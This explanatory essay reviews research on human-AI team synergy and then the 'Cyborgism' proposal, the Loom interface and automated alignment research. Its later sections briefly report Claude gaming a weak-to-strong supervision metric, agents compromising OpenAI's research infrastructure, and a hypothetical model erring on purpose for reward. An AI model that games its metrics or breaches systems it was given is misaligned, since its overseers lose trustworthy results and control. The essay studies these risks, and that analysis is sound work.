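| Team against person alone (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of person and AI (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both reviews, AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second comparison is demanding, since an employer may not know beforehand which of them is better. In the 2026 update, it is also based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence of a trend, because the intervals overlap and the studies differ.

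The results behind these averages also varied widely. I², a measure of heterogeneity, is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling chance. It was above 90 per cent for every figure in the table, so some combinations did much better than average and others much worse.

In the 2024 review, the outcome depended heavily on who was better alone. Teams did better than either people or AI alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, which rose to 90 per cent when they worked with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55 per cent accuracy, and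 working with the AI raised this to 69 per cent, still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The 2026 update also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each step. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

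### What the person has to get right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when synergy occurs in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Then only their disagreements matter:

team's correct answers = AI's correct answers + AI errors the person fixes − correct AI answers the person spoils

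A person and an AI together beat the AI alone if the person corrects more of the AI's answers than they spoil. They beat the person alone if following the AI corrects more errors than it introduces. Synergy requires both conditions. If the team sometimes rejects an answer that the person and the AI agree on, those cases count too.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and a person on 80. If the person corrects 4 of the AI's errors but changes 6 of its correct answers to wrong ones, the team gets 88 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If the person corrects 6 errors and introduces 3, the team gets 93 right. This is synergy, because the team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

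A person who corrects an AI's answers can easily spoil more than they fix. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, the person gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. The person will be right on 8 of the AI's 10 errors and wrong on 18 of its 90 correct answers. They will disagree 26 times, and the AI will be right in 18 of those cases. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss would, on average, fix 4 answers and spoil 9, leaving the team with 85 right.

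If the AI improves until it is right 98 per cent of the time, while the person stays at 80, they will disagree in 212 of 1,000 cases, and the person will be right in only 16 of those. Someone who cannot recognise most of those 16 would do better to accept the AI's answers. The later history of centaur chess looks much like this.

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven clinical studies. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Three studies showed synergy, and in all three the doctors alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes.

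Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in all four failures lost far more correct answers by sticking to their own opinion than by deferring to the AI, which suggests a different cause. In a study of knee scans, radiologists who were wrong at first when the AI was right kept their answer 238 times and changed it 46 times. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave in only 21 times out of 223. Radiologists working with the AI scored 77 per cent, and the AI alone scored 80. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so doctors may behave differently with a system they know from daily work.

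### Better ways to combine them

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so the person had to judge the AI's answer case by case. One alternative is to give each side the parts of the task it does best, as Licklider wanted. Only three experiments in the review fixed such a division in advance, too few for a useful estimate.

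Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, which had more evidence to draw on, found both a larger gain over people alone (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in experiments where people and AI divided the work to some extent. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if dividing the work had no effect. But these comparisons between experiments were exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

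People might also judge the AI better if they could learn from experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions that gave such feedback.

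Berger and colleagues estimated synergy at 0.12 with feedback (interval −0.28 to 0.34) and −0.17 without it (−0.37 to 0.00). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: 0.30 with feedback (−0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). An AI's explanations may help only people who have had a chance to learn when those explanations are reliable.

This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but the intervals are wide and no study compared the same task with and without feedback. Learning may also lead people to defer to the AI. In three studies with detailed records, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals. Deferring more can bring a team up to the AI's level, but the team can exceed that level only if people catch the AI's errors.

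Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5 per cent right alone. They improved by an estimated 16 percentage points when they could talk to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that scored only 39 per cent by itself, and by 24 points with GPT-4o. The teams with GPT-4o also beat the 71 per cent that GPT-4o scored alone. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

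Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an earlier experiment with 1,621 people, who got advice and an explanation from the AI but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The comparison favours dialogue, though the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems. Both language models were also far weaker than those available in late 2026, and a weaker model leaves more errors for a person to fix.

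*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a more practical task. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock each period without knowing future demand. In the most successful arrangement, a standard algorithm recommended an order, a language model revised it and gave its reasons, and the participant decided. These teams scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives, which were the language model without a person and a person without the language model. Both alternatives still had the algorithm's recommendation.

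Participants helped by catching problems the language model missed. For example, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The model did not always notice, and participants responded by ordering more. But when the model placed the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods, the average score was 0.464, below the 0.482 the model scored alone.

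The gain was also uneven across the three products in the game. In a stricter test for each product, Baek and colleagues gave each participant who had played without the language model the higher of their own score and the model's. They then compared the average with that of different participants who had played with the model's advice. They found a clear average gain for one product, an uncertain gain for another and a slight, uncertain loss for the third, where the model did well by itself.

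## Can alignment researchers think with AI and keep the steering to themselves?

Alignment research has no score for its hardest problems, unlike a stock-control game, which scores every order. Part of the job is also deciding whether AI systems deserve trust at all. OpenAI nevertheless planned to hand much of this work to automated research assistants, with people mainly overseeing them. *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous janus (2023), proposed instead that alignment researchers think with language models through special interfaces and do all the steering themselves. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture coined the name "cyborgism".

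### Why a poor agent might be a good partner

The proposal relies on base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. A base model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text opens like a physics lecture, the model continues the lecture. Dupuis and janus called such a model a simulator. It can write the words of a character with goals, but they held that it has none of its own and so never pushes the text towards an outcome.

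A base model therefore makes a bad research assistant. It loses coherence over long documents, and one mistake tends to lead to more because the mistake becomes part of the text it is continuing. It has no information about the present situation except what the prompt contains. Its output also varies widely from one attempt to the next.

Dupuis and janus argued that the same traits help someone looking for ideas. A small edit can send a drifting model in a new direction. A model that works only from the current text can start afresh, while people get stuck in a line of thought.

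High variance helps because a person can throw away the bad attempts. If the quality of a model's suggestions follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected quality of the best of n suggestions = μ + cₙσ

where cₙ grows with n and is about 1.54 for ten suggestions. Suppose a reliable model averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15. The reliable model usually wins if each makes one suggestion. With ten suggestions each, the reliable model's best averages 68 and the erratic model's best averages 73. The advantage depends on a person who can recognise the best suggestion.

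Companies usually try to remove these traits. They train a base model further, often on human ratings of its answers, until it stays on task and avoids obvious mistakes. Dupuis and janus thought this narrowed what a user could get out of the model. They also thought it was dangerous, because it adds the coherence, reliability and persistence towards a goal that a base model lacks and would need to be a powerful agent.

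Dupuis and janus extended the argument to systems that only answer questions, which are close to tool AI. A system that answers hard questions well has to break them into parts, keep track of its reasoning and try to be correct. An agent needs the same abilities, so they considered research on question-answering systems similarly risky. They proposed leaving the model as it is and having a person supply the goals and the long-term plan.

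### Steering with Loom

Their main example was Loom, an interface janus built that displays a model's text as a branching tree. Suppose a researcher types "The trouble with rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes is that", and Loom generates five continuations. Two turn into fiction and one is obvious, so the researcher prunes them. In another, the model makes small mistakes on purpose to collect the reward. The researcher tidies that sentence and asks for five more continuations from there. If none of these is useful, the researcher can go back to the fifth original continuation, which Loom has kept as a separate branch.

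A user can steer the text a great deal this way while writing very little. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 20 such choices supply 60 bits, enough to pick one path from about a billion billion. janus usually branched again within a paragraph, and the largest resulting tree ran to about 10,000 pages.

janus designed Loom after working with clumsier interfaces and finding out what they lacked. This resembles Engelbart's bootstrapping, though Dupuis and janus do not cite him.

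Their test of control is that "the human is the only one steering". Approving an agent's output does not meet this test, because by then the agent has already chosen which possibilities to explore and which to drop, and its reasons may be hidden inside a neural network. A Loom user makes those choices at every fork. The test therefore requires the human alone to steer the thinking that leads up to a decision, whereas Licklider was content to let person and computer share that thinking.

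Even in Loom, the model contributes more than the test suggests, because the user's 60 bits select among paths and the model supplies nearly everything on each path. While janus was still using an earlier interface, a character in a generated story began describing a "Loom of Time". janus steered the story towards more information, and the model produced an operating manual for the device that covered its user interface and principles for its operators. janus had aimed for some revelation about the problem but had not anticipated a manual.

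### Three ways to fail

Dupuis and janus named three ways their plan could fail. One was that it might not work, or not well enough to matter. They admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. The main item was janus's account of using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was too weak. The benefits were mostly indirect, such as learning early how these models behave.

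The tools might also turn into agents. Dupuis and janus compared this to designing a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and the aiming system, but cannot predict every gust of wind. A computer that corrects its course in flight makes the missile far more accurate, but the engineer gives up a little of the steering to the computer. Alignment researchers may be tempted to take the same step, since every choice they make in Loom is a record that someone could use to train a model to choose for them.

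They worried most that other AI researchers would use the tools to build more capable systems faster. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and restricting access, but noted that these measures would probably fail if the tools worked very well. In that case they were prepared to shut the project down.

### Who controls the cyborg?

One commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they are part of. Dupuis agreed that answering this question seemed critical, because the whole point was to work out how to build systems that leave the human fully in control.

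That reply is a major concession, because a test of control is of little use if nobody can tell when a system passes it. Another participant in the thread suspected that a failure would look less like a power struggle and more like new goals that neither the person nor the model had before. A third supported the project but thought it false to say without qualification that only the human steers, since some steering happens inside the model and simulated characters sometimes seem to pursue goals.

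The problem is harder because users who can't separate their own thoughts from the model's text can't reliably tell whether they chose the direction. One reader described feeling no barrier between the two during some sessions. janus had felt this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, though seeing several continuations at once made any single one feel more arbitrary.

The other main objection was speed. One commenter argued that, under Amdahl's law, the person becomes the bottleneck, and doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50 per cent. Someone replied that full AI agency would eventually win, but that nobody yet knew how far human-steered AI could go first, which is much like Licklider's case for an interim of human-computer partnership. Another commenter pointed out that the bottleneck is also a safety feature, because a slow cyborg with bad goals can do only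 so much damage.

### From Loom to group discussion

The follow-up work soon moved away from base models. *Pantheon Interface* (Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen, 2024) presented a program in which AI prompts the human. The user types a stream of short thoughts, and AI characters respond with questions and comments meant to provoke ideas the user would not otherwise have had. In Pantheon, the model is supposed to adapt to the user, rather than the user to the model as in Loom.

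Dupuis and Vanhanen had intended to build the characters from base models. Their prompts produced interesting personalities, but these turned into nonsense when a user entered text, which looked nothing like the prompt. The variability that *Cyborgism* had counted as a strength made base models unusable for the characters, so the published version used chat models for them and kept a base model only to predict the user's next thought.

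In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024), who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, found language models useful for programming but got "just garbage" on alignment theory. The models agreed with everything, summarised Demski's points and reasoned badly when adding to them. Demski had not run systematic experiments and had mostly used models older than Claude 3. Demski also suggested that models help beginners more than experts, so they might have been more useful for programming partly because Demski is a better alignment researcher than programmer.

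Demski still wanted more collaborative AI and objected to OpenAI's aim of building an automated alignment researcher. Researchers whose main approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research have not said what work the AI should speed up. Demski proposed pairing engineers with safety researchers who had an approach of their own and could test the tools on it.

Dupuis and Vanhanen have since founded Mosaic Labs, where they are developing Nexus, a platform for better group discussions. The aim is still to improve human thinking, but Dupuis now draws on research into collective deliberation and digital democracy. LessWrong's topic page on *Cyborgism* is still a stub, and several of the posts it lists are about other subjects, such as brain emulation.

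### The rival plan gets results

Automated alignment research has meanwhile produced measurable results. In 2026 Anthropic gave copies of Claude a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's full potential − weak teacher's score)

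A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working for five more days and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 for about $18,000. But Claude gamed the metric in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

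Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and used the benchmark scores to improve it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours, a fairly short time for developing a training method. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

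*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) seems to contradict that last finding, reporting that research agents still do best when they work with people, who matter most for ideas. But the two studies set different tasks. Chen and colleagues supplied the benchmarks and asked for better scores, while *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of benchmarks. Together they suggest that people now add a good deal until someone has defined success in numbers, and little after that. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

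The figures from inside OpenAI cover its whole research organisation, not just alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They still failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

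Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, surveyed technical workers and distinguished between how much AI speeds up their work and how much value it adds. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in minutes, much faster than before, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

### What the agents have overtaken

The premise that language models make poor research agents was reasonable in 2023 and is now false. Dupuis and janus also expected that agents would be close to posing an existential threat by the time they became really useful, leaving very little time to use them. Agents have since done useful research without a catastrophe, but that does not show how much time remains. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for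 two weeks.

The strategic case against turning base models into agents has also weakened. The largest AI companies are all training agents, so an alignment researcher who refuses to improve them delays their development very little.

The missile argument has held up much better. Companies have gradually given AI systems more control because each step made the systems more useful. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

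The warning about hidden steering also stands. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly in a sufficiently advanced AI, so they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and must judge how strong that evidence is. Agents may make errors that are harder to spot than human ones, and may produce so many results that nobody notices when several share the same flaw. A person who approves the final safety case would be basing that decision on work that contains those errors.

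Steering at every fork would expose more of the reasoning to a person, but Dupuis and janus never showed that the person would catch such errors. Their method is also least practical on the tasks where agents are strongest, which are long series of experiments with a clear score. It is more likely to work early in research, when researchers are deciding what to measure and finding a few good ideas justifies reading through many bad ones.
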